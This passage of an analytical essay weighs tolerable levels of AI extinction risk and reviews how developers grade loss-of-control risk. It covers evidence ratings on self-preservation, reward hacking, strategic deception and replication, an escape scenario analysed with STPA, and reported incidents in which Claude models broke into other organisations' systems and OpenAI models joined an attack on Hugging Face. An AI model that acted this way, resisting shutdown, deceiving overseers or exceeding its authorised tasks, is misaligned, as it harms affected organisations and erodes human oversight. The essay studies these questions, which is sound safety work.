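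Taleb and colleagues are right that a constant yearly tolerance, applied forever, permits a cumulative extinction risk that approaches 100%. A limit on cumulative risk avoids this problem. Suppose a regulator set a limit of 1% for all time. It could allow 0.5% in the first decade, 0.25% in the second, and half the previous decade's allowance in each decade after that. The allowance for the tenth decade would be about 1 in 100,000, and the total would never exceed 1%.

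The essay's objection about postponement still applies, because a later government could restore the full 1%. If this happened every decade, each decade would carry a 0.5% risk, and the cumulative risk would reach about 5% in a century and 39% in a thousand years. This makes a cumulative limit hard to keep but not incoherent, and a later government could abandon a limit of zero just as easily.

The series of gambles might also end if AI succeeds. A reader commenting on the essay objects that success with AI is "not just another draw out of the extinction urn", because it would bring lasting safety. The essay allows exceptions if AI would lower the total risk of extinction, or if the alternative were worse than extinction, such as permanent totalitarian rule.

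Whether AI would end the series is disputed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never failed, however advanced AI became and whoever attacked or misused it. He therefore wants a permanent ban on superintelligence rather than a pause. Business Insider reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9%, because he thinks avoiding it would require complex software to have no bugs for a century. A constant risk of about 6.7% a year would add up to that figure.

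Yampolskiy may be right that people would have to maintain control year after year, against ever more capable systems. Someone who accepts this prediction about how the risk will change can still set a limit on cumulative risk, though they would expect superintelligence to exceed it.

### If extinction is infinitely bad

Suppose that extinction is infinitely bad, and that people should judge each option by its expected, or average, value. Any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so

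10⁻⁹ × (−∞) = ½ × (−∞) = −∞.

If extinction is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion risk of it has the same expected value as a one-in-two risk, and no finite benefit can outweigh either. A threshold that permits the smaller risk and forbids the larger one would then treat equally bad options differently.

Taleb and colleagues argue that the harm is infinite by adding up destruction over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, whereas they take gains to be "necessarily finite". But humanity would not have lasted forever. If it would otherwise have survived for another billion years, the loss might be 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ lives, which is finite. And if permanence makes a harm infinite, then a permanent benefit, such as a cure that every later generation would use, should be infinite too.

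The argument also undermines the ban it is supposed to support. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, found this flaw in Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. Pascal reasoned that belief offers some chance of an infinite reward, so its expected value is infinite and must exceed that of disbelief. Hájek points out that a person could toss a coin and believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinite, so this plan has the same expected value as belief. So does believing only if a lottery ticket wins, or going out for a beer, since the drinker has some chance of becoming a believer anyway. Every action then has the same expected value, so comparing expected values no longer helps anyone choose.

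The expected value of a ban on AI is also minus infinity, because an asteroid could still wipe out humanity. Building AI as carelessly as possible has the same expected value, so the argument, taken strictly, gives no reason to prefer a tolerance of zero to a tolerance of one half.

One solution is to compare the probabilities directly. Hájek describes a proposal by the philosopher George Schlesinger that, when several options have infinite expected value, people should choose the one that makes the prize most probable. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, likewise reject the idea that all gambles on an infinite reward are equally good. The corresponding rule for extinction is to choose the option that makes it least probable, so a one-in-a-billion chance is much better than a one-in-two chance.

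Under this rule, probabilities matter again, but no risk above zero is tolerable because people must always keep reducing it. They would have to give up every medicine and every comfort to lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰. Beckstead and Thomas call the corresponding attitude to infinite rewards "infinity obsession" and find it deeply troubling. The rule would not necessarily lead to a ban on AI either, because people would have to build AI if doing so would lower the total risk of extinction even slightly.

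A simpler repair is to treat extinction as finitely bad. Hájek shows that Pascal's argument becomes valid if the reward is finite but large enough to sway the most doubtful person who gives God's existence any real chance. Similarly, if extinction is 100 million times as bad as the benefits of AI are good, the break-even risk is about 1 in 100 million, which justifies a very low tolerance. In *Taking stock of infinite value*, Bartha (2007) instead defends infinite value, arguing that the problems Hájek raises disappear if people use relative utilities, which compare outcomes with one another.

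Another reason to treat extinction differently does not depend on its harm being infinite. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that expected values are a good guide to road safety because accidents are numerous enough to average out. If compulsory seat belts reduce the expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. A nuclear war allows no such averaging. This is a good reason to be stricter about extinction than its expected harm alone would justify, but it does not justify a tolerance of zero.

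### The cost of any rule for tiny probabilities

Another puzzle arises when the values are finite. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. Next he offers 100 years at 99.8%. Each new ticket is good for ten times as many years as the last and is slightly less likely to work. Every trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

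They prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, people should give up something good and certain for a tiny chance of something vast. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes permissible to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the remaining theories, one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

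A risk threshold is timid. Someone who would accept at most a 1% chance of dying that night would make ten trades and refuse the eleventh, although it looks as good as the tenth. Someone with a tolerance of zero would refuse the first trade, keeping one certain year over a 99.9% chance of ten. Someone with no limit would keep trading and almost certainly die that night. The complaint that a threshold forces an odd choice at its edge is fair, but it also applies to a tolerance of zero, which forces the same kind of choice at the first trade.

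Beckstead and Thomas also examine ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some cutoff. Whether a risk is ignored can then depend on how finely people divide up the outcomes. Suppose a regulator ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100 million, and AI has a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. As a single outcome, extinction is above the cutoff. But if an analyst splits it into 1,000 scenarios with a probability of 1 in a billion each, the regulator would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by considering the probability of an outcome at least as bad as the given one, much as an exceedance threshold does. The threshold therefore has to apply to the combined probability of every route to extinction.

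### If nobody knows the probability

A limit on probability is useful only if people can tell whether a system meets it. Supporters of zero tolerance argue that there is no agreed way to calculate the probability of losing control of AI, so there is nothing to compare with the limit. Since the harm would be irreversible, they conclude that people should refuse the risk altogether.

Taleb and colleagues call the problem "ill-defined mathematically", but their reasoning also relies on infinite harm. If a loss is infinite, even a slight chance that its probability is above zero makes the expected loss infinite too. Navaie doubts that a numerical target suits alignment without relying on infinite harm or concluding that zero tolerance is the only alternative.

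Ignorance of the probability supports refusal only if we also assume that people who propose a dangerous activity must first show that it is safe. Without that principle, ignorance would support permission as much as refusal, because if the probability is undefined, nobody can say that it is above zero either. Taleb and colleagues hold this principle for harms that could spread to the whole world.

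Uncertainty about probabilities is also normal. Hansson writes that the only clear-cut cases of known probability seem to be textbook ones, such as dice and coins assumed to be fair. If a limit made sense only when people knew the exact probability, limits for aircraft and reactors would make no sense either, although their risks are much less uncertain than those from AI.

An upper bound on the risk is enough for some purposes, as in the debate over colliders, but the bound depends on how much confidence one demands. In a note added in 2015, Kent explained that the bounds based on the Moon's survival were the risks at which the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Lowering that chance to 5%, the usual standard in statistics, would make the bounds about three times higher. Nobody can derive a low bound for advanced AI by the same method, because it has no natural counterpart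 like the cosmic-ray collisions that resemble collider experiments.

People can also compare a range of risk estimates with a limit, such as 1 in 100 million. If someone thinks the risk from an AI system is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the whole range is above the limit and the system clearly fails. If the range runs from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100, a cautious regulator would go by the upper end and refuse to approve the system. Experts disagree so much that this may happen often. But the regulator would be refusing because nobody had shown that the risk was low enough, and better evidence could change the decision. Under a tolerance of zero, evidence that the risk was only 1 in 10 billion would make no difference.

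### Risking lives without consent

The argument from rights would apply even if everyone agreed that the risk was exactly 1 in 100 million:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed by others.
2. That right forbids others to impose any risk of death on a person who has not consented.
3. Building a system that might cause extinction imposes such a risk on everyone, and not everyone has consented.
4. So nobody may build it, however small the risk and however large the benefits.

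Hansson sets out the strict right in the second step in order to reject it. It would prohibit driving through a town where other people live, and he calls it "socially untenable". Requiring everyone's actual consent would have the same effect, because one resident could veto a neighbour's car and the neighbour could veto the resident's coal fire. If everyone blocked everyone else in this way, the result would be what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates". He is also sceptical of relying on hypothetical consent, because reasonable people follow different rules when they decide under risk.

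One compromise is to say that the right no longer applies below a certain probability of harm. Hansson cites an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Traditional theories of rights hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Because they set no minimum for harm, they have no principled way to set a minimum for probability, so the number would have to come from outside the theory. This is a real gap, but it shows only that a tolerance cannot be derived from rights alone, and a democratic decision might still set one.

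The comparison with driving gives AI companies only limited support. Most people benefit from a system that lets others drive, they have some say over its rules, and no car accident could kill everyone. With AI, a few companies would impose the risk, and people who never used their products would bear as much of it as the companies' shareholders.

Hansson gives two examples in which the total harm is not all that matters. In one, a Swedish factory's benefits to the country outweigh the harm its pollution does to health, but its neighbours suffer all the pollution and get only a small share of the benefits. In the other, a gas leak forces a choice between sending in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, and releasing gas that would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, yet Hansson thinks a rational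 person might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. Extinction would kill everyone alike, so any unfairness in risking it would lie mostly in who benefits from taking the risk and who decides whether to take it.

In other work Hansson has defended a weaker right, under which others may expose a person to risk if the exposure is part of a fair system that also works to that person's advantage. By this standard, a company could not justify a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction merely by showing that the risk is small. It would also have to show that the people at risk were being treated fairly. This is a strong objection to letting companies choose their own tolerance, but a fair system could still include a tolerance above zero.

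### Whether anyone could follow a rule of zero

Hájek discusses regularity, the principle that a rational person gives a probability of zero only to contradictions. A chess program that causes human extinction is absurd but not contradictory, so someone who accepts this principle and tolerates no risk of extinction would have to forbid chess programs. They would also have to forbid banning chess programs, since a ban might conceivably lead to extinction. Every option, including doing nothing, exceeds the limit, so the rule cannot help anyone choose.

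Taleb and colleagues would apply their precautionary principle only to threats that could ruin a whole system, so they reject the complaint that such caution would keep everyone at home. A person who crosses the road at the wrong moment risks one life, and the mistake does not spread. They count genetically modified crops as a systemic threat, but not nuclear energy on a small scale.

This restriction lets people get on with ordinary life, but it is less helpful when every option carries some risk to everyone. Taleb and colleagues also do not consistently insist on zero. They allow people to treat some risks as practically impossible, and write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ "is not quite worrisome". If every chance of ruin were infinitely bad, that rise should worry them as much as any other. In effect, they accept a tolerance of at least 10⁻³⁰.

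In everyday speech, "no risk" usually means a risk too small to matter for the purpose at hand. Hansson gives the example of a person who opens a revolver, finds it empty and says they know it is not loaded. If someone else then points it at the person's head and asks to pull the trigger, the person can reasonably refuse, because the possibility of a mistake now matters even though the evidence is the same.

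Companies could follow a ban on superintelligence without estimating any probability, but the ban would not reduce the risk to zero. The argument from repetition also applies to it. If each year brings a 1% chance that someone breaks a worldwide ban, the chance that it holds for a century is 37%. Breaking a ban is less final than extinction, since governments might discover the breach and stop it in time. A ban could therefore still be the safest choice, but its supporters would have to argue that it carries less risk than the alternatives.

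A more workable rule would forbid any AI system that increases the total risk of extinction. It would permit a system that lowered the risk overall, which is one of the exceptions in *On extinction risk over time and AI*. But applying the rule requires estimates of the risk with and without the system, so anyone who claims that such probabilities are undefined cannot consistently apply it.

Kent considers a similar objection to his own very strict limits, that they are utopian and would halt many human activities. He thinks it is premature to give up on them before anyone has identified specific activities that would have to stop. He argues that more theoretical research, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for the Brookhaven collider significantly. This is a reasonable defence of a limit such as 10⁻¹⁵ per year, because research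 can lower a bound a great deal. It does not support a limit of zero, because no amount of research could show that an activity meets it.

### A presumption against any catastrophic failure

Navaie takes the middle position that any catastrophic failure rate above zero is "presumptively unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise". This is not a tolerance of zero, because evidence can overturn the presumption. The precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues similarly forbids an action suspected of threatening severe harm to the public at large unless there is "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe.

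If nobody can estimate the risk of a new system, a presumption against going ahead requires the developer to wait. With only a numerical limit, such as 1 in 100 million, the developer might argue that it has not broken the limit and may go ahead.

Navaie is mainly concerned with research practice, and argues that alignment researchers should look for the rare failures that a good average can hide and scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. Of the ten alignment papers in the pilot study, only the four on robustness or deliberate attempts to make models fail reported worst-case or adversarial results. The other six were about training models with human feedback or about models' internal workings.

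It is less clear what would overturn the presumption. If "exhaustive" means testing every case, the analysis of a general-purpose model will never end and the presumption amounts to a ban. If it means doing enough analysis, someone has to decide how much is enough. They also have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because the analysis could at best show that the rate is very low.

The phrase "near-certainty" raises the same difficulty. Confidence of 99.99% may count as near-certainty in most sciences, but it would usually leave far too much doubt for a regulator with a tolerance of 1 in 100 million.

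A presumption therefore works best together with a tolerance. A regulator could refuse every system that might be able to cause extinction until its developer showed that the cumulative risk was below a stated limit. If that limit were very low, the regulator would have to refuse all such systems for now, just as it would with a tolerance of zero. The two policies would lead to different decisions only if the evidence improved enough for a developer to meet the limit.

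## Judging acceptability without a probability

Companies and regulators have to make decisions about AI systems before anyone can reliably estimate the probability of losing control of them. Most therefore use a substitute, such as a rating of the evidence, a limit on a test score or a grade in words. Some of these methods avoid probabilities, but others depend on an unstated probability, which is harder to check.

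### Rating the evidence

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the quality of the evidence for a danger rather than its probability. They argue that an exact probability would be hard to justify, whereas reviewers can judge the quality of a study. They consider only active loss of control by systems that seek power.

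From earlier accounts of how this might happen, they took eight properties that would contribute to it, and selected 19 studies that had tested AI models for them. Three of the researchers then scored each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A model that seems to know it is being tested may only have memorised the questions.
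- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property or only a part of it.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", decided by majority. A single "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. Two or more "reasonable" scores made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found evidence against it. Any other result counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property and checked how much stricter or more lenient scoring would change the verdict.

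| Property | Studies | Verdict | Strict to lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself elsewhere) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only looked right in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
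| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it earns reward) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when people are testing it) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
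| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", because no property received a stronger rating. They stress that this is not a probability and does not mean the risk is unlikely. They do not calculate a combined rating, since nobody has a validated model of how the eight properties interact.

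The main weakness is that the experiments are artificial. In one study of self-preservation, researchers put 16 models in a crisis where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goals, so the models may just have been solving the problem in front of them. In a study of reward hacking, models trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on went on to rewrite their own reward function in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The two studies of replication reached different conclusions about whether models were close to achieving it.

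The ratings are also partly subjective. The three raters agreed unanimously on 60% of the 75 scores, but nearly 79% of their individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. On one standard measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.24, and on another that suits such lopsided scores, they scored 0.67. The raters had also seen the same AI-generated lists of possible flaws. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking demonstrations of danger, yet no property reached "highly plausible".

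Evidence about the most dangerous properties may never improve much. Nobody could responsibly release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads and resists removal, so Uuk and colleagues suggest that high external validity may be impossible to achieve. Their rules would still allow a strong verdict, because a study with reasonable construct and content validity needs only a cautionary score for external validity. One study of situational awareness was rated "highly implausible" on that basis. But an experiment that was safe because it was very unrealistic would score "insufficient", and its evidence would count as speculative however alarming the result.

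Because this method avoids giving a probability, it cannot show whether a risk is acceptable. A risk rated "weakly plausible" could have a yearly probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. A regulator could halt development when some property becomes "highly plausible", but companies could then stay below the limit by running poor tests. The ratings are better suited to deciding what to study next, which is how Uuk and colleagues mainly use them.

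### What has happened since mid-2025

The 19 studies cover models available up to mid-2025, and the conclusion about situational awareness is probably the most outdated. The newer Claude models in Anthropic's simulated test reasoned about whether their surroundings were real, so they had at least partial situational awareness.

Real incidents have also occurred, including the four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI did not find out for a week. It then paused training new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

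The harm in these incidents was real, so the usual objection about artificial settings is much weaker. The incidents are strong evidence of agency but weaker evidence of self-preservation or strategic deception, since Anthropic found that Claude had pursued only its assigned tasks and had not tried to evade oversight.

### Looking for unsafe interactions

Engineers can also look for ways in which a system could become unsafe, without asking how often each would happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when a system leaves its safe limits and whoever is supposed to keep it there fails to do so. The analysis has four steps, shown here for an imaginary AI agent that runs experiments inside a company:

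1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss might be that the model escapes, and the hazard that it can reach the internet while nobody is watching.
2. Draw the control structure. A supervisor sets the agent's permissions, and a log tells the supervisor what the agent has done.
3. List the unsafe control actions. The supervisor might grant internet access for the wrong task, or withdraw it too late.
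4. Work out how each could come about. The log might arrive only the next morning, or the supervisor might wrongly believe that the computers have no outside connection.

Nothing in this example has to malfunction, since the log can be accurate and the agent can do exactly what its developers trained it to do. Barrett and colleagues chose STPA for their 2025 paper on loss of control partly for this reason. Older methods work well when engineers can trace an accident to a faulty part, but AI systems learn and adapt, and can contribute to an accident without malfunctioning. The paper provides prompts that link general causes of lost control, such as delayed information or a controller's mistaken understanding of the situation, to particular features of AI. It demonstrates them with the example of an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

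The fourth step fits the recent incidents well. Anthropic ran its tests in the false belief that Claude had no internet access, and OpenAI's information arrived a week late. Asking in advance how Anthropic would discover an open connection might have prevented the first problem without any estimate of probability.

STPA avoids a probability by leaving the decision about acceptability to someone else. It can make a system safer, but it cannot show that the system is safe enough. If an analysis finds 200 unsafe scenarios and the developer eliminates 190, someone still has to judge whether the remaining ten are unlikely enough to accept and whether the analysts missed any others. Barrett and colleagues do not try to address alignment or whether a company should train or deploy a more capable system. They consider it an open question whether the framework could apply to superintelligence, and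 they have not yet fully covered systems with several AI agents or systems that improve themselves.

### Criteria in the EU's Code of Practice

Developers who follow the EU's Code set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Under the commitment reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, these criteria determine whether a developer keeps developing, selling or using a model. According to CSET, the criteria are risk tiers that the developer must define in advance, in measurable terms based on the model's capabilities. Developers may add risk estimates to their tiers but do not have to.

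Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 shows what such tiers might look like for loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, it had two exploratory levels of "instrumental reasoning" for misalignment. The first required automated monitoring, and the company was still working out what the second should require.

The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for uncertainty and failed safeguards. For example, a developer might regard a model as acceptable if it completes fewer than half of a set of tasks that involve copying itself. If better prompting might raise the score by 15 percentage points, the developer could set its working limit at 35%.

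The Code does not fix the size of the margin, and choosing one requires a judgement about probability. If errors in the score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, a margin of 8 points will be too small about one time in 20. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take a margin of about 24 points. A developer that picks 15 points has therefore accepted some chance of error, even if it has not calculated that chance. A generous margin also cannot correct a badly chosen limit. For example, stopping at 35% is too late if a model that completes 20% of the tasks is already dangerous.

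### A limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted one of the few numerical limits that a developer has set explicitly for loss of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, its framework of August 2025 required a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. MASK first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then puts it in a situation that encourages it to say something else. The company planned to add limits based on other tests.

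The limit is easy to check, but the result is very weak evidence about the risk of loss of control. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. Many of the lies also follow from the role the test gives the model, such as defending a company's reputation, whereas the lies that matter most for loss of control would serve the model's own aims. A scheming model that recognised the test could answer honestly throughout and get a perfect score.

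The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not connected the limit to any threat scenario or particular safeguard. For biological and chemical risks, the same framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Nobody can tell which limit permits more risk, because the two tests measure different things, even though the second number is ten times lower. To justify a limit of one in two, xAI would need a reason, other than the dishonesty rate itself, to think that a model just below the limit has a low enough probability of escaping control.

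### Anthropic's grades

Anthropic grades the risk from misalignment in words. The series began with Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, who considered whether a model's own misaligned actions could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The company has since published further assessments:

| Date | Models | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
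| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" |

In April Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept its grade at "very low". In August it raised the grade to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic added that the evidence might still support "very low". The grades show that the company became more worried, but not whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

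In an outside review, METR (2026) accepted the grade "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it isn't available for an unreleased model, and it would be weak evidence if a model were waiting for a better opportunity.

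METR has been more critical of Anthropic's separate grades for the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its review of the February assessment, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported a grade of "very low". For the August models, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but disagrees about the company's early warning threshold, which it considers the models may already have crossed.

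The terms of a review matter too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August assessment when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Doing arithmetic with words

The August assessment also combines verbal grades as if they were numbers. It divides misalignment into kinds, such as misalignment the company already knows about and hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere. For each kind, it treats the risk as the product of three factors: how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would cause and how likely safeguards are to fail.

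For known misalignment, the grades are roughly high, low and low. If "high" means nearly certain and "low" means one in ten, the product is about 1 in 100. If "low" instead means one in 1,000, the product is about 1 in a million. Two readers could therefore accept every grade and reach results that differ by a factor of 10,000. This calculation treats the second factor as the chance of a catastrophe, although Anthropic grades the expected harm.

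In a second example, the conclusion is worded more strongly than the claims that support it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose each reason alone would lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to 20%. Four independent reasons would lower it to about 0.4%, but if all four relied on the same evidence, it would stay at 20%.

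It is doubtful that the supporting claims are independent, because much of Anthropic's case assumes that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without detection. If that assumption is false, several of the claims become weaker at once. Writing down numbers would make the company state how much it was relying on independence, though it would not settle how independent the claims are.

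### Stopping a release without a number

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can act on a judgement without estimating a probability. In September 2026, it cancelled the model's release, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and one of whether it reported what it had done.

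This is better evidence of a working limit than most published policies provide, since the company gave up a major product. Comparing a model with its predecessor is also much easier than estimating how likely either is to escape control. However, the comparison can show that a new model is acceptable only if the old one was, and deciding whether it was still requires a judgement about absolute risk. The comparison can also miss a danger that neither test measures.

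OpenAI also describes an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block the model even from internal use. This matters for loss of control because a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company before public release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of this internal risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one assessor for several companies could at least make their verbal grades easier to compare.

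### Whether words are more honest than numbers

The argument for using words rather than probabilities is that words don't imply knowledge nobody has. If Anthropic had written "1 in 40,000" instead of "low", many people would have taken the figure for a measurement, though it might have had no more basis than the limits for the imaginary firm RobotCorp. A word may encourage readers to examine the argument behind it.

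But readers disagree about what the words mean. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 report that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed.

Defining the words helps only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested such phrases on people in 24 countries, who tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their estimates were closer to the intended range when the sentence also included the numbers. But the panel's lowest category, "exceptionally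 unlikely", covers everything up to 1%, so it does not distinguish a risk of 1 in 200 from 1 in 100 million. A scale for extinction risk would need several more categories below 1%.

Verbal risk ratings also cannot be added up. If ten companies each describe their risk as "low", nobody can say whether the total is low. If each puts its risk at 1 in 10,000 per year and the risks are independent, the total is about 1 in 1,000 per year. A company that distrusts precise figures could express as much uncertainty with a wide range as with a word, and a regulator could still compare the range with a limit.

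Critics of verbal grades also point out that nothing could prove them wrong, since a catastrophe may or may not happen when the risk is "low". But an estimate of 1 in 40,000 for a single catastrophe is almost as hard to refute. Numbers have a clearer advantage for smaller events that happen often enough to check. If Anthropic had published a probability that Claude would break into another organisation's systems within a year, people could have compared it with the incidents that followed. One such forecast would prove little, but several dozen would show how often events the company calls "unlikely" happen.
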